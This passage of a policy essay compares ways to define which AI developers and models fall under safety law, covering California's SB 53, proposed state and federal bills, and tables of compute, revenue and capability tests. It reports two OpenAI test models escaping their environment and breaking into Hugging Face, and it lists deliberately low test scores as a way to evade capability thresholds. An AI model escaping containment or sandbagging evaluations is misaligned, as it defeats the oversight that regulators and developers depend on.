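There is also a good argument for regulating the company rather than each model. A model's ability depends on experiments, private methods and other models, and its own training-compute total may leave out most of these. If a company distils a large model into a small one, or spreads its work over ten rounds of training, a company-wide rule covers every stage without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It can also cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing.

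*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives another reason to focus on companies. SB 53 relies on developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to disclose evidence about risks, and on government to verify it. This evidence concerns a company's security and working practices as well as its models.

One objection to this approach is that revenue doesn't measure danger. A well-funded start-up may train a powerful model before it sells anything, while a large company may build only ordinary ones. The California legislature accepted in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous.

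The level of the revenue test is also a political compromise. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a $100 million test, which lawmakers added to the compute threshold to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September they had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. A company with $200 million in revenue would have met the original test but not the final one, even with the same models.

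Research spending is closer to what matters, because a company has to spend heavily before it can train a powerful model. But companies decide which spending to label as research, and a large company may spend most of its budget on products that have little to do with frontier models.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, has tests for developers that include training with more than 10^26 FLOP, a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, and more than 500 AI staff. The measure separately requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities, which would exclude a large company whose AI is ordinary.

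### What California is considering

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The state said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

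A company has to report an event under SB 53 only if it involves a frontier model and counts as a "critical safety incident". Later proposals mostly concern the kind of incident and the stage of development. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

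In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the review is to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those companies had recently reported. Lowering the compute threshold would help if a model in such an incident had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but the company would still have no duty to report an event outside the definition.

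The review's recommendations, published on 18 November, include state standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

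These changes would make the compute threshold less decisive. A company below it would still have to meet the basic standards, and independent testers could notice a capable model during training even if its total compute was low. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that work with the legislature on the recommendations will start in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

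A California bill announced in December would select companies by how they rank against each other. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would target the five fastest-moving AI companies and limit the share of computing power they can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

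A rule covering the top five companies doesn't become outdated as a 10^26 threshold does, but the sixth company might be nearly as advanced and escape it. Someone also has to define "fastest-moving", which brings back the problem of measuring capability. To check the share of computing, regulators would need chip-hour accounts like those Dean and Larsen propose, because a model's training total doesn't show how a company divides its chips.

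### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum level of regulation and add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced the SAFE AI Act on the same day. In December the newsletter Transformer described that draft as placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

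The right measure depends on what the law is meant to do. If a developer that crosses the threshold only has to publish a report, covering an ordinary model by mistake does little harm. If the developer has to wait for approval, the same mistake could delay a harmless product by months, so approval should depend on tests of the model itself. A limit on how fast capabilities grow has to be based on a measure of capability, because a company can make its models much better without using more operations.

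### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is meant for large developers. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would cover start-ups.

Sacks is right if compute is the only test. At Clark's prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million with 8-bit numbers, or about $14 million with 16-bit numbers, and many start-ups can raise that much. But the effect of Anthropic's proposal depends on how the law defines "large". Few start-ups would count as large under SB 53's revenue test of $500 million.

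If California lowered the compute threshold in its definition of "frontier model" to 10^25 operations, start-ups that trained models above that level would have to meet SB 53's lighter duties even if they had no revenue. To avoid extending those duties to more start-ups, the state would have to keep the threshold at 10^26 for small companies and use 10^25 only for large ones.

### Joining measures together

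No single measure does well on every test, as the table shows.

| Measure | Known before training? | Easy to calculate? | Can outsiders check it? | Likely way to avoid a limit | Comparable across architectures? | Comparable across number formats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP total | Mostly | Yes | Partly | More efficient methods | No | Roughly |
| Bit-weighted total | Mostly | Fairly | With format records | Fewer bits | No | For machine time only |
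| Effective compute | As a forecast | No | With access to methods | Favourable reference runs | In principle | In principle |
| Standardised chip-hours | Yes | With agreed ratios | Yes | Higher utilisation | No | For machine time only |
| Cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | More efficient methods | No | For machine time only |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Yes | With access to the model | Moving training to later stages | For pretraining only | For pretraining only |
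| Capability tests | No | No | With access to the model | Deliberately low scores | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue or spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delaying sales or relabelling spending | Not affected | Not affected |

Lawmakers can combine measures so that one corrects the errors of another, but the effect depends on whether the law requires every threshold to be met or only one. A law that applies only above both 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue spares start-ups but still misses efficient models. If exceeding either figure is enough, the law covers more models, both dangerous and harmless.

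The next table applies four rules to invented models from two companies, a large one with revenue above $500 million and a start-up with no revenue. Each company has an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a highly capable one trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule for full safety duties | Large company, ordinary model | Large company, capable model | Start-up, ordinary model | Start-up, capable model |
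|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Above 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Missed | Exempt | Missed |
| Every model of a company above $500 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Missed |
| Above 10^24 FLOP and a high score on capability tests | Exempt after testing | Covered | Exempt after testing | Covered |

The plain compute threshold misclassifies all four models, because in this example the more efficient models are also the more capable ones. Adding a revenue test corrects the result only for the start-up's ordinary model. A rule for whole companies covers the large company's capable model, so such a rule is useful against distillation and low training totals. Only the rule with capability tests classifies all four models correctly, provided that the tests work and nobody cheats.

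That rule resembles the filter that Heim and Koessler describe, with a threshold low enough to allow for a few years of improvement in methods. It requires more testing. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly a million dollars at Clark's prices, so many small developers would have to have their models tested. Regulators could start with a short standard test and reserve the intensive examination for models that do well on it.

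The European Union already has a version of this arrangement, since test results can overturn its presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California could add similar powers to SB 53 while keeping the FLOP total as an early warning.

Pretraining loss could serve as a second warning during the run. Suppose a developer expects a loss of 0.85 from a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP but reaches 0.78 halfway through. The operation count would not reveal anything unusual, but the unexpectedly low loss would be a reason to test the model early. Losses aren't comparable between companies, but that doesn't matter here because the developer is comparing the loss only with its own forecast.
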